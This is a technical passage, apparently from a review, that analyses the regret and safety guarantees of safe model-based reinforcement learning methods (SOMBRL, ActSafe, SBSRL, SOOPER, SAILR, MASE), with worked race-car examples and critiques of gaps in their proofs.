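This is the counterpart of the loss 2βσ(x_n) in the problem with one choice. There is one more difficulty, because U_n(π_n, μ_n) is the uncertainty along the drive that the agent imagined. If the real car goes somewhere else, the data may not reduce that uncertainty. To connect the two, the proof applies the value-difference lemma again, with ‖σ_n‖ in the role of the reward:

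U_n(π_n, μ_n) ≤ (1 + κ_n) U_n(π_n, f).

Here κ_n has the same form as λ_n, with the largest possible uncertainty in place of G. The imagined uncertainty can therefore be large only if the real drive is informative too. Uncertainty along the real drives runs out as before: its squares add up to at most a multiple of the information gain, so its sum over N episodes is at most of order √(N Γ_N). Both λ_n and κ_n are proportional to β_n, which grows like √Γ_N. Multiplying the three factors gives the theorem of Sukhija and colleagues: with probability at least 1 − δ,

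R(N) ≤ O( Γ_N^{3/2} √N ).

They also prove sublinear regret for discounted problems and for learning without resets. The earlier algorithms that search over all plausible models have comparable bounds for problems with a fixed number of steps.

The bound is sublinear only if Γ_N grows more slowly than the cube root of N, whereas in the problem with one choice, growth slower than the square root was enough. Common kernels meet this condition, but the bound can take very many episodes to become useful. With six state coordinates, two controls and all hidden constants set to 1, Γ_N for a linear kernel is about 8 ln N, and the bound falls below N, an average loss of 1 per episode, after about 1.5 million episodes. For the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, Γ_N grows like (ln N)⁹, and the bound falls below N after about 10⁵⁷ episodes. The theorem therefore guarantees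 that the average loss per episode tends to zero for these kernels, but it gives no useful estimate of how long a real car would need.

### ActSafe and its set of safe policies

A SOMBRL agent will drive into a tyre if its model is uncertain enough there. ActSafe, a two-stage method (As et al.), instead explores only with policies from a set S_n that it can certify as safe. The set starts as S_0, a non-empty collection of policies known to stay within the budget, for example from a simulator or demonstrations.

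The pessimistic cost of a policy is its worst expected cost over all dynamics that every episode so far has left plausible:

P_n(π) = max_{f ∈ M_n} J_c(π, f).

ActSafe adds a new policy π to the set if a policy π' already in it satisfies

P_n(π') + D(π, π') ≤ d.

D(π, π') is a bound on how much the expected cost can rise when the agent switches from π' to π. It averages over drives under π' and adds up, for each step,

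min( L_c ‖π'(s_t) − π(s_t)‖, 2C_max ) + T C_max · min( L_f ‖π'(s_t) − π(s_t)‖ / σ, 1 ),

where C_max is the largest cost per step, and L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. The first part covers the cost of the changed action itself. The second covers its effect on the rest of the drive, and it comes from the same comparison of two bell curves as in the value-difference lemma.

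Safety follows by induction. If the model is calibrated, the true cost of π' is at most P_n(π'), so the true cost of π is at most P_n(π') + D(π, π'), which is at most d. Because S_0 is safe and each added policy is safe, with probability at least 1 − δ all policies in S_n are safe in every episode.

The set S_n can grow only where P_n(π') is below the budget, and P_n(π') falls as the model improves. During its first stage, ActSafe therefore picks the policy in S_n and the plausible model that together maximise the accumulated uncertainty. After each drive, the agent refits the model, recomputes the pessimistic costs and enlarges the set.

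The first stage makes the model accurate for all safe policies, including those the agent never tried. The agent always runs the safe policy with the highest estimated uncertainty, so once that uncertainty is low, it is low for every other safe policy too. As and colleagues show that the largest uncertainty among the safe policies falls roughly as 1/√N after N episodes, apart from factors in Γ and β. Once it is low enough, the predicted cost of every policy in the safe set is within ε of its true cost, and the set can expand by one step. The same argument then applies to the larger set.

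Let R_H^ε be the set of policies that H such steps could reach from S_0 if the agent knew all costs to within ε. ActSafe's theorem states that after n* episodes, where n* is at least of order

(H + 1) T⁶ Γ β⁴ / ε²,

the agent can return a policy whose reward value is at most ε below that of the best policy in R_H^ε. To do so, it picks the policy in S_n with the highest worst-case reward. Halving ε makes the first stage four times as long, and doubling the length of the drive makes it 64 times as long.

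H can also be very large. Suppose costs are at most 1, L_c = L_f = 1, T = 300 and σ = 0.1, and a known policy has 0.1 of its budget to spare. The new policy's commands, on a scale from −1 to 1, may then differ from the known policy's by only about one ten-millionth at each step. Changing the steering by 0.5 throughout the drive would take about 4.5 million expansions.

Some safe policies remain out of reach however long the agent learns. Suppose the car's known policies all pass the tyres on the left, while the fastest route passes them on the right. If every gradual change from one route to the other includes a policy that drives into the tyres, the agent cannot get to the fastest route in small safe steps, so R_H^ε does not contain it. The theorem then compares ActSafe only with the best policy that passes on the left.

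### Why reward-free exploration bounds only the simple regret

ActSafe's theorem does not bound the reward earned in the first n* episodes. In each of them the agent can lose as much as TR_max, where R_max is the largest reward per step. The regret proof for SOMBRL relies on the chosen policy having the highest optimistic reward, so that a large loss implies large uncertainty. This implication no longer holds when the agent chooses policies by uncertainty alone.

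After the first stage, the theorem allows a loss of ε per episode. The resulting bound on the total,

R(N) ≤ n* T R_max + (N − n*) ε,

grows linearly with N for any fixed ε. Continuing with the task reward does not guarantee a smaller loss, because the agent no longer looks for data about the policies it isn't using.

One could get a sublinear regret bound by fixing N in advance and choosing ε accordingly. The first stage adds regret proportional to 1/ε² and the second adds regret proportional to Nε, so with ε proportional to N^(−1/3) both grow like N^(2/3). Halving the average regret would then take eight times as many episodes, compared with four under a √N bound. This calculation ignores the growth of Γ and assumes that the reachable set contains a policy as good as π*. As and colleagues do not claim this bound. Wendl and colleagues object that learning the dynamics first restricts the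 theory to simple regret. Their objection therefore holds for the theorem as it stands, although the restriction is not absolute.

Reward-free exploration has an advantage when the task may change. At the end of the first stage, the model predicts the value of every safe policy to within ε for any reward with the same upper limit. The car could then plan a route to a new destination without exploring again. SOOPER's single objective instead directs data collection towards one task.

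### Sampled dynamics in place of the worst case

ActSafe's pessimistic cost P_n(π) again requires a search over all plausible functions. As and colleagues replace this search with an approximation in their code, and SOOPER replaces it with a cost penalty based on the value-difference lemma. Vignola and colleagues criticise such methods for giving up the guarantee or being too cautious. Their algorithm, SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning), draws M random dynamics functions f¹, …, f^M from the Gaussian process before learning starts. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost satisfies

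J_c(π, f^m) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for every m from 1 to M.

The guarantee requires that at least one of the samples lies within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics at every input and in every coordinate. The agent does not know which sample this is, so it imposes the limit on all of them. By the argument behind the value-difference lemma, the cost under the close sample differs from the true cost by at most

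Δ_ζ = ζ √D T² C_max / σ,

where D is again the number of state coordinates. Subtracting Δ_ζ from the budget makes up for the difference, so the true cost is at most d. This holds in all episodes and for the final policy, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

A fixed function can be close to a random one because its norm is bounded. Let p be the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process, with its mean subtracted, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The theorem asks for

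M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − (p e^{−B²/2})^D ).

With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, about 490 samples are enough for one coordinate, but six coordinates need about 60 trillion. Even this is optimistic, because the tightening Δ_ζ must be smaller than the safety margin Δ of the initial policy. For T = 300, σ = 0.1, C_max = 1, D = 6 and Δ = 0.1, ζ must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, and a random function almost never stays that close to zero. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large and report that far fewer gave safe policies in practice. With so few samples, however, the theorem no longer covers the algorithm, the same weakness they criticise in earlier methods.

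As data arrive, SBSRL clips each sample to the current error bounds. If a sample predicts a speed of 2.6 metres per second after a turn and the bounds run from 1.9 to 2.3, the clipped prediction is 2.3. The true value lies within the bounds, so clipping never moves a prediction away from it, and the sample that was already close to the truth stays close. The other samples become less extreme, which allows more policies to pass the test. Safety requires only the first clipping, to the bounds that hold before any data are collected.

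SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a constraint. In each episode it maximises the task reward under the mean model, subject to the safety limits and to

U_n(π, μ_n) ≥ ε / (2λ_n),

with λ_n from the value-difference lemma and G set to the larger of the maximum reward and cost per step. The agent can follow the task reward as long as the resulting drive is informative enough. In the earlier example with the tyres, the wide loop earned 5 and had an accumulated uncertainty of 0.2, while weaving earned 3 and had an uncertainty of 2. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent first drives the loop. Once repeated laps have pushed the loop's uncertainty below 0.1, it has to weave, which eventually lets it certify the gap between the tyres. It therefore does not get stuck on the loop, as the optimistic agent with a small bonus did.

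Learning stops when no safe policy meets the threshold. The lemma then guarantees that the mean model predicts the reward value of every safe policy to within ε/2. The agent returns the policy with the highest predicted reward, and the prediction errors for this policy and the best alternative add up to at most ε. Vignola and colleagues prove that learning stops after on the order of Γ³/ε² episodes. Their full expression also grows like T⁶, as ActSafe's does, but has no factor for the number of expansion steps.

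Both theorems assume Gaussian noise and a fixed number of steps per episode. They differ in what the agent must know at the start and in which policies they cover:

| | ActSafe | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Initial safety | Some policies that respect the budget on the real system | A policy that stays Δ below the budget under every model within the initial error bounds |
| What the norm bound B limits | The dynamics f | The difference between f and a prior model |
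| Smoothness | Lipschitz dynamics and cost, with constants that appear in the safety test | Lipschitz prior model and kernel |
| Policies in the comparison | Those reachable in H expansion steps | Those connected to an initial safe policy by a continuous path of policies with a safety margin |

SBSRL's condition on the initial policy is stricter, because the policy has to be safe by a margin for a whole class of models. But a good simulator can serve as the prior model, and B then has to cover only the gap between simulator and reality. A smaller B narrows the error bounds and reduces the number of samples. Like ActSafe's theorem, SBSRL's does not cover safe routes on the far side of the tyres if no continuous path of safe policies leads there.

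Although SBSRL uses the task reward from the first episode, its theorem bounds only the simple regret. Before stopping, the agent may repeat a drive whose uncertainty is just above the threshold. The proof limits the number of such episodes but not the reward lost in each one. In the example, every lap of the loop earns 4 units less reward than the gap, however little the lap adds to the model.

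## Proof that every learning episode stays within the safety budget

ActSafe and SBSRL certify a whole policy before the drive begins. SOOPER lets the learned policy π_n propose any action and checks it just before the car carries it out. If the action could use up too much of the budget, the prior policy takes over. Wendl and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that this rule keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget d, with probability at least 1 − δ for all episodes together. The theorem puts no condition on π_n, so a badly planned drive should reduce reward without breaking the safety guarantee. However, its proof has a gap when the dynamics are noisy.

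### The test before each action

During the drive, the agent keeps a running total of its discounted cost:

c_{<t} = c(s_0, a_0) + γ c(s_1, a_1) + … + γ^{t−1} c(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

To this it adds an estimate Q_n of the cost from step t onwards if the car carries out the proposed action a_t once and the prior policy drives from then on. The result is the test quantity

Φ_t = c_{<t} + γ^t Q_n(s_t, a_t).

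If Φ_t is below d, the car carries out a_t. Otherwise the prior policy takes over.

The most direct pessimistic estimate would be the prior's highest expected cost over all plausible dynamics,

V̄(s) = max_{f̃ ∈ M_n} E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ], starting from s_0 = s,

but this requires the same search over functions that makes ActSafe's pessimistic cost so hard to compute. SOOPER uses the mean model and penalises uncertainty instead:

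Q_n(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + λ_pessimism ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ) ].

The simulated drive starts in state s with action a, the prior chooses all later actions, and the car moves according to μ_n plus noise. The coefficient is the discounted one from the value-difference lemma:

λ_pessimism = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √D) β_N / σ.

By the lemma, the penalties make Q_n at least as high as the worst case, so the agent never has to find the worst model. Any action that passes the test with Q_n would also pass with the exact worst case, but an action that passes with the exact worst case may fail with Q_n.

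The coefficient uses β_N, the largest of the widths β_n, so it works for all N episodes. C̄ includes the bound on the kernel because the regret proof applies the same lemma to the uncertainty itself.

The agent computes Q_n between episodes, so during an episode it only has to evaluate a stored function and add the running total. If the cost function is also unknown, the agent replaces c in Q_n with the highest cost that its data allow for each state and action.

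### Five steps with a budget of 1

Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1 that rises as the car gets closer to a tyre. Let d = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table shows one drive, in which the learned policy steers towards the gap between the tyres.

| Step t | Cost so far, c_{<t} | Q_n of the proposed action | Φ_t | Policy in control | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | learned | 0.10 |
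| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | learned | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.85 | learned | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.11 | prior | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.92 | prior | 0.05 |

At step 3, the car has used 0.52 of its budget. The proposed action could add as much as 0.729 × 0.80 = 0.58, so the test fails and the prior takes over. The car can still finish within the budget, because the test at step 2 already accounted for a handover at step 3, with an expected total of at most 0.85. If the car stops after step 4 and incurs no further cost, the actual total is 0.63.

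The handover point can move later as the model improves, which is how SOOPER expands what it can do safely. Suppose 0.25 of the 0.80 at step 3 is an uncertainty penalty, and later drives reduce that penalty to 0.05. Q_n is then 0.60 and Φ_3 is 0.96, so the same action passes and the car gets further into the gap.

### The induction and its two cases

Write V(s) for the true expected cost of the prior policy from state s, and let

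Y_t = c_{<t} + γ^t V(s_t).

Y_t is the expected cost of the whole drive if the prior takes over at step t. When the model is calibrated, Φ_t is at least the average of Y_{t+1} over the noise in the next transition. So if an action passes, the prior can take over at the next step and, on average, finish the drive within the budget.

The proof is by induction over the steps of a drive. At step 0 the car has used none of the budget. If a_0 passes, the average of Y_1 is below d. If it fails, the prior drives from the start, and by assumption it stays within the budget.

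For the inductive step, suppose that a_{t−1} passed, so the average of Y_t is below d. If a_t also passes, the average of Y_{t+1} is below d and the induction continues. If a_t fails, the prior takes over and the drive's average cost is the average of Y_t, which is below d by assumption.

Two cases then cover the cost of the whole episode:

- **The prior takes over at step k.** The expected cost is the average of Y_k, which is below d because a_{k−1} passed. If k = 0, the assumption about the prior gives the bound directly.
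- **The prior never takes over.** Φ_t is then below d at every step. Since Q_n cannot be negative, c_{<t} is also below d at every step, so the total never exceeds d. This holds for each such drive individually, not only on average.

Ending an episode early cannot break the limit, because costs are never negative.

The base case uses the budget bound for each starting position separately, but the assumption only requires the prior to meet the budget on average over starting positions. Suppose the budget is 1, and the prior's cost is 1.2 from half of the starting positions and 0.2 from the others. The prior's average cost is 0.7, which is within the budget. However, SOOPER may use nearly the full budget from the positions where the prior's cost is 0.2, which raises the average to about 1.1, over the budget. A slightly stronger assumption, that the prior meets the budget from every starting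 position, fixes this.

### Why the prior has to keep control

The first case uses V(s_k), the cost of following the prior from s_k to the end of the episode, so the proof in the appendix keeps the prior in control once it has taken over. The rule in the main text appears to repeat the test at every step, even after the prior has taken over. At step 4 of the example, where Φ_4 is 0.92, the learned policy would take back control under the main-text rule, but the prior stays in control in the proof.

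If the learned policy can resume control, the cost after step k is no longer V(s_k), so the first case doesn't apply. Lucky outcomes under the prior could also lower Φ_t and allow the learned policy to take new risks.

The regret proof also depends on the handover being permanent. SOOPER trains π_n in the planning MDP, a simulated problem. In this problem, the episode ends at the handover, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn over the rest of the drive. The value of π_n in this problem under the true dynamics is therefore a lower bound on what the real car earns, and the proof starts from this bound. If π_n took back control and drove worse than the prior, the car could earn less than the bound.

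A permanent handover can lose a lot of reward. After one failed test at step 3 of a 300-step drive, the cautious policy would control the car for the remaining 297 steps, even if the danger passed after ten.

### Small risks that the test does not add up

The first case of the proof treats the handover step k as fixed before the drive, but k depends on the noise. The learned policy continues while Y_t is low, and the prior takes over when an unlucky transition makes Y_t high. Handovers therefore tend to happen on drives that have gone badly, and the average of Y_t at a fixed step doesn't limit their cost.

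The gap matters even if the agent knows the dynamics exactly. Let d = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. At each of the first ten steps, the learned policy proposes an action that takes the car so close to a tyre that noise pushes the car into it with probability 0.09. A collision costs 1 at the next step, and the prior otherwise drives at no cost. The first proposal has Φ_0 = 0.99 × 0.09 ≈ 0.089, which is below the budget. If the car misses the tyre, c_{<1} is still zero, so the next proposal is also below the budget.

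After two such steps, the expected discounted cost is 0.17, and after ten it is 0.58, nearly six times the budget. By then the probability of a collision is 61 per cent, although every action passed the test. The running total counts only collisions that happened, so it omits the risk from earlier steps that ended without one.

Theorem 1 therefore needs a further condition to rule out such sequences. One sufficient condition is that the handover step does not depend on the noise, as when the dynamics are deterministic. Without such a condition, the test still keeps the cost of the learned policy's steps below d on every drive. Any excess over d comes after the handover, when the prior takes over a car that is already about to hit a tyre.

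### SAILR adds up the risk of each action

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a rule that does account for repeated risks. Their algorithm, SAILR, also relies on a backup policy μ, but it compares each proposed action with what the backup would do in the same state. Let Q̄(s, a) be an estimate of the expected cost of taking action a and then following the backup, and let Q̄(s, μ) be the same estimate when the backup also chooses the first action. SAILR blocks a and lets the backup act if

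Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η.

The difference on the left is the advantage, the cost that the action adds. The threshold η is the same at every step and does not depend on how much budget the agent has used.

This kind of comparison is useful in states where the backup cannot help. If a walking robot is certain to fall whatever it does, no action adds any risk, so SAILR leaves the learner in control. Wagener and colleagues argue that rules based on the total predicted cost can be too conservative in such states. SOOPER uses a rule of this type, so it would hand control to a prior that cannot prevent the fall.

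The safety proof uses an identity known as the performance difference lemma: the expected cost of the combined policy equals the backup's expected cost plus the discounted sum of the advantages along the way. Each advantage is at most η, and the estimate Q̄ may be too low by a small amount ξ per step. The expected cost is therefore at most

Q̄(start) + (ξ + η)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a combined slack of 0.001 per step can add up to 0.1 over the whole drive. If η and ξ are both zero, the agent's expected cost is no higher than the estimate for the backup. In the tyre example, each close pass has an advantage of 0.089, so SAILR with η = 0.001 would block the first one. The bound covers every step, so it still holds if the learner takes back control after the backup has acted.

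The same identity might be used to repair SOOPER. The agent could start from the prior's expected cost and add each action's discounted advantage, whether or not a collision followed. The first close pass would then use 0.089 of the 0.1 budget. The second would bring the total to 0.177, so it would fail the test. With a learned model, the agent would need error bounds on both values in the advantage.

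For training, SAILR treats an intervention as the end of the learner's episode, as SOOPER does in its planning MDP. SAILR's theorem uses a fixed final reward of −1 rather than an estimate of what the backup would earn. Since at least one action in every state passes the test, the best policy in this modified problem never triggers an intervention. Wagener and colleagues therefore guarantee that the final policy is almost as safe as the backup even with the intervention switched off, whereas SOOPER's theorem covers π_n only while the test is running.

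SAILR assumes that the backup policy is safe from the starting states and that the estimate Q̄ has small errors, but it does not need smooth dynamics or a calibrated model of them. It also assumes that the unsafe states are known in advance and that an agent can never leave one after entering it. This last assumption fits a robot whose run ends when it falls, but not a car that can touch a tyre and keep driving.

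The guarantee on reward is weaker than SOOPER's. If P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, the returned policy can fall short of the best policy by up to 2P/(1 − γ), plus the error of the learning algorithm. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and P = 0.01, the first term is 2 out of a possible 100. More training with the same intervention rule does not reduce this term. Wagener and colleagues suggest improving Q̄ with new data, but Wendl and colleagues object that this suggestion comes without formal conditions under which P would go to zero.

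### MASE relies on an emergency stop

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues present MASE in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their agent can take an emergency stop action in place of a backup policy that would drive it to the end of the episode. It receives a penalty for stopping, based on its uncertainty, and so learns to avoid situations in which it would have to stop.

The stop action must be available and safe in every state. Wendl and colleagues call this restrictive, because the action can in effect stop time. A real car travelling at 3 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 0.9 metres to stop, so braking is too late if the agent detects the danger half a metre from the tyre. SOOPER's test covers a longer period, since Q_n includes the cost of everything that happens while the prior brings the car back under control.

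MASE also has a different type of constraint. It requires the agent to remain in safe states with high probability, while SOOPER limits the expected cost of a drive. Wachi and colleagues prove that one version, GLM-MASE, learns a safe and near-optimal policy. Their proof assumes a generalised linear CMDP, in which the unknown parts of the problem are linear functions of known features, passed through a fixed curve.

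## What the proofs assume and how far they reach

The regret theorem of Wendl and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER's cumulative regret satisfies

R(N) ≤ O( Γ_{N log N}^{7/2} √N ).

The number of steps the car has driven after N episodes is proportional to N log N. The exponent 7/2 comes from a factor β_N⁶, which grows like Γ³, and a factor √Γ from adding up the uncertainties. The safety theorem has the same list of assumptions but uses fewer of them.

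### Noise and smoothness

Both theorems rely on the value-difference lemma, in which Gaussian noise smooths out the effect of a prediction error. Suppose the noise instead moves the car exactly 1 centimetre forwards or backwards, with equal probability. If the model is wrong by 1 millimetre, neither position it predicts matches either of the two possible real ones, and the expected value of the remaining drive could change completely. Wendl and colleagues remark that the proofs extend to a richer class of sub-Gaussian noise, whose large values are no more likely than a bell curve's. The two-valued noise is also sub-Gaussian, so the lemma must need a further condition, such as a smooth density. The error bounds on the model require less, and *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) proves its bounds assuming only sub-Gaussian noise.

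SOOPER's safety theorem assumes Gaussian noise added to the state, but in simulation the algorithm tolerated noise added to its commands. Wendl and colleagues added uniform random numbers of up to 0.25 to commands on a scale from −1 to 1, using priors trained without this disturbance. On all five tasks the cost stayed within the budget, and performance did not drop. They regard this result as consistent with the theorem, but it is evidence about the algorithm and does not extend the proof to noise in the commands.

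The real car also departs from the assumption because its commands and position measurements arrive late. The next state then depends on earlier commands, and the deviations from f are no longer independent. Adding recent commands to the state would restore independence, but it would also add inputs to learn about.

The Lipschitz assumption matters less than its place in the list suggests. Berkenkamp and colleagues need it because their system has no noise, so if the dynamics can jump, a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour. In SOOPER, noise smooths out such jumps, and the safety test doesn't use the Lipschitz constants. They appear in the regret proof, where they limit how much reward the car can lose when one action replaces another, and so they affect the size of the bonus. They look dispensable even there, because the proof then treats the two actions as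 if they were as far apart as possible, and it could use the largest reward per step instead.

This is fortunate because the race car's reward and cost are not Lipschitz continuous. The reward includes a bonus that starts abruptly 0.3 from the goal, and the cost jumps from zero to the car's kinetic energy at the edge of a tyre.

### The norm bound and calibration

If the agent's limit B on the RKHS norm of the dynamics is too small, the error bounds may be too narrow somewhere, and neither theorem applies. The agent gets no warning, because it computes the same formulas whether or not B is large enough. If B is too large, the theorems hold, but the agent is too cautious and the regret bound is much looser. The bound contains the factor β_N⁶, so doubling the width β multiplies it by 64.

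The safety proof requires only calibration from B. Berkenkamp and colleagues likewise accept any calibrated model for safety and use Gaussian processes only to analyse exploration. SOOPER's code uses neural networks, which come without a proof of calibration. Calibration alone doesn't produce learning, however. A model whose uncertainty estimates are always enormous is calibrated, but an agent using it would follow the prior policy forever.

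There is also a small error in the probabilities. Calibration holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and so does part of the assumption about the prior. Without further information, both are guaranteed to hold together only with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90 per cent rather than 95 for δ = 0.05.

### Resets and episode length

Each episode starts with a fresh budget. Without resets, the running total would continue, and every cost would be discounted from the agent's first step. For γ = 0.99, a collision at step 1,000 would use 0.00004 of the budget, so almost anything would soon pass the test. Sukhija and colleagues proved sublinear regret without resets for problems with no safety limit. Adding a limit would first require a different definition of the constraint, and Wendl and colleagues leave this case open.

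The theorem also requires the episodes to grow longer. Episode n lasts

T_n = ln n / ln(1/γ)

steps, which for γ = 0.99 is 298 steps in episode 20, 458 in episode 100 and 687 in episode 1,000. The value J_r counts rewards over an infinite drive, and the agent collects no data after step T_n. With this schedule the missing part has a discount weight of 1/n, and these weights add up to only about ln N. If every drive lasted 300 steps, the weight would stay at 0.05. The sum of the weights would then grow in proportion to N, and so would the regret bound. A theorem for drives of fixed length would have to count only the rewards within the drive, as the main results for SOMBRL and ActSafe do.

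### What the prior policy must be able to do

SOOPER makes a stronger assumption about its prior policy than ActSafe makes about its starting set. ActSafe (As and colleagues) requires at least one policy that stays within the budget on the real system, whereas SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) requires a prior that does so under every model that is plausible before learning begins. Only the true dynamics matter when the prior runs, but the assumption covers every plausible model because nobody knows which one is true. If the prior exceeds the budget on the real system, the safety guarantee can fail in the first episode.

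The prior must also choose its actions at random, from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_a that is cut off at the limits of the controls. The reason lies in the data. When the test rejects an action of the best safe policy π*, the prior drives instead, so the car doesn't collect the measurements that would show the action to be safe. A random prior sometimes chooses a similar action itself. The proof therefore limits how much more likely π* is than the prior to choose any given action. For two controls between −1 and 1, the limit is

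C = p_max · 2πσ_a² · exp(4/σ_a²),

where p_max is the highest probability density that π* may have. This requirement also changes the comparison slightly, since it excludes policies that always choose the same action in a given state.

The constant C is 343 p_max for σ_a = 1, 14 million p_max for σ_a = 0.5 and about 10¹⁷² p_max for σ_a = 0.1. The regret bound contains C². A prior with σ_a = 1 steers almost at random and is unlikely to be safe near a tyre, but a prior that steers precisely makes the bound enormous. The formula allows for the worst case, in which π* chooses full left and full throttle where the prior favours the opposite. If their preferred actions never differed by more than 0.2, the exponential factor for σ_a = 0.1 would be about 7 instead of 10¹⁷³.

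The most demanding condition is that, from every state, the prior's expected cost must be no higher than that of π*. A cautious policy can easily fail this in states it normally avoids. In the earlier example of three drives, the budget was 0.5, the gap between the tyres earned 9 and the wide loop earned 5. Suppose that halfway through the gap, the car has used 0.1 and π* would use another 0.2. A prior that has only practised the loop might use another 0.6 from there. Handing over to the prior would then bring the total to 0.7, so the test blocks this route even if the agent knows the dynamics exactly.

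Wendl and colleagues remark that in this case SOOPER converges to the best policy that is safely reachable from the prior, meaning that at every step the prior could take over and finish within the budget. In the example, this policy may be the loop. The regret against π* then grows by 4 every episode, and only the regret against the loop can be sublinear. Unlike ActSafe and SBSRL, SOOPER doesn't need a gradual change from a known safe policy to the new one, so it can learn to pass the tyres on the other side if the prior can rescue the car there.

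### The safety gap δ_c

For the regret to be sublinear, the test must eventually stop blocking π*. At step t of a drive under π*, consider

d − ( c_{<t} + γ^t c(s_t, a_t) + γ^{t+1} V(s_{t+1}) ),

averaged over the action and the next disturbance, where V is the prior's true expected cost. This is the budget that would remain if the prior took over at the next step. The safety gap δ_c is the smallest value it can take. Once the uncertainty penalty is below δ_c, the test should accept the actions of π*, and the proof uses Markov's inequality to bound the probability of a handover by the expected penalty divided by δ_c.

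Wendl and colleagues define δ_c as a minimum over time steps, but their proof uses the lowest value over all time steps and all possible histories of the drive, and assumes this value is positive. The justification is that π* is strictly feasible, J_c(π*) < d, and that the prior's cost is no higher than that of π*. This argument is correct for averages, since the remaining budget averaged over all drives is at least d − J_c(π*) at every step. But the test is applied to individual drives, and the remaining budget can be negative on some of them.

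Suppose d = 0.5 and π* hits a tyre in 30 per cent of its drives, at a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost is 0.3, so it is strictly feasible with 0.2 to spare. After a collision, the running total is 1, the remaining budget is at most −0.5, and the prior takes over for the rest of the drive. More data cannot change this, because the cost has already occurred. If π* would have earned 2 more than the prior after the collision, the agent loses 0.6 per episode on average. Unless the agent makes up for this loss in some other way, its regret grows linearly with the number of episodes.

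So strict feasibility does not imply a positive δ_c. In this example, the implication fails even with bounded noise. With Gaussian noise it fails in almost every problem of interest, because a large enough disturbance can throw the car into a tyre from anywhere, step after step. Such drives are extremely rare, but a minimum over all histories includes them. The minimum is then positive only if the budget covers the worst possible drive, in which case the constraint has no effect. The running total thus makes the test too strict after a collision, in addition to making it too lenient before one.

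The definition of δ_c also averages over the actions that π* might choose, while the test checks only the action that π* has chosen. If half the actions would leave 0.3 of the budget and the other half would exceed it by 0.1, the average margin is 0.1, yet the test rejects half of the proposals.

One could probably prove a weaker theorem by fixing a positive gap and letting p be the probability that a drive under π* ever falls below it. Those drives add at most p times the largest possible loss to the regret of each episode. Suppose π* keeps five standard deviations of noise away from the tyres and is near them for ten steps. Then p is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the largest loss is 100, so the extra regret is at most about 0.0003 per episode. The regret would still be linear in principle, but the extra term would be negligible in practice. It would be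 large for a π* that accepts a collision in 30 per cent of its drives.

Wendl and colleagues allow π* to come arbitrarily close to the limit, as a policy that trades cost for reward usually will, so the gap δ_c may be small even when it is positive. Their regret bound contains 1/δ_c², which grows as the gap shrinks. The DOPE bound for finite problems doesn't have this factor. It depends on how far the baseline stays below the budget, and π* may use the whole budget.

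For SOOPER, one could compare the agent with a slightly more cautious policy that leaves a gap δ' and gives up reward in proportion to δ'. Ignoring Γ, the total regret would then be of order √N/δ'² + Nδ'. This is smallest when δ' shrinks like N^(−1/6), which would make the regret grow like N^(5/6).

### Which kernels make the bound sublinear

The factor Γ_N^{7/2} √N is sublinear in N only if Γ_N grows more slowly than N^{1/7}. The growth rate of Γ_N depends on the kernel and on m, the total number of state coordinates and controls. For example, a car with four state coordinates (two for position, plus heading and speed) and two controls (steering and throttle) has m = 6.

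The Matérn kernels are a common family with a parameter ν that sets how smooth the functions are. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, obtained a growth rate of N^(m/(2ν+m)) for them, apart from logarithms. Their method assumes a uniform bound on the kernel's eigenfunctions, and Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, know of no proof that Matérn kernels satisfy it. They derive the rate without this assumption, remove the logarithms and prove a matching lower bound. Inserting the rate into the regret bound gives a power of N with exponent

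1/2 + (7/2) · m/(2ν + m).

This exponent is below 1 only if ν > 3m. For the car, ν must exceed 18, whereas typical choices are 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2. With ν = 5/2, the bound grows like N^2.4, which is weaker than the trivial linear bound. SOMBRL's bound without a safety limit, Γ^{3/2} √N, requires only ν > m to be sublinear, so the safety limit triples the threshold on ν here.

Functions in the RKHS of a Matérn kernel have about ν + m/2 derivatives, so with ν > 18 and m = 6, the car's dynamics would need more than 21. A squared exponential kernel avoids the condition on ν because its Γ grows only like a power of log N, but it requires even smoother dynamics. The values of a function in its RKHS in one small region determine the function everywhere. This rules out a throttle that has no further effect above a certain command, because the dynamics would be constant in that direction in one region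 but not in another. The regret bound is not sublinear for the kernels that allow such kinks.

All these rates also restrict the inputs. Those quoted in *Bayesian Analysis of Combinatorial Gaussian Process Bandits* (2023) require a compact set, and those of Janz and colleagues apply to bounded sets, but Gaussian noise can carry the state outside any such set. On an unbounded set, one could take every measurement far from all the others, so each would yield as much information as the first. Γ_N would then grow like N, and the regret bound like N⁴.

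This looks repairable, because a function with bounded norm under a bounded kernel is bounded, and the largest of a billion Gaussian disturbances is usually about six standard deviations. So with high probability the states stay in a region that grows very slowly, which should add only logarithmic factors to Γ.

### How many episodes the bound needs

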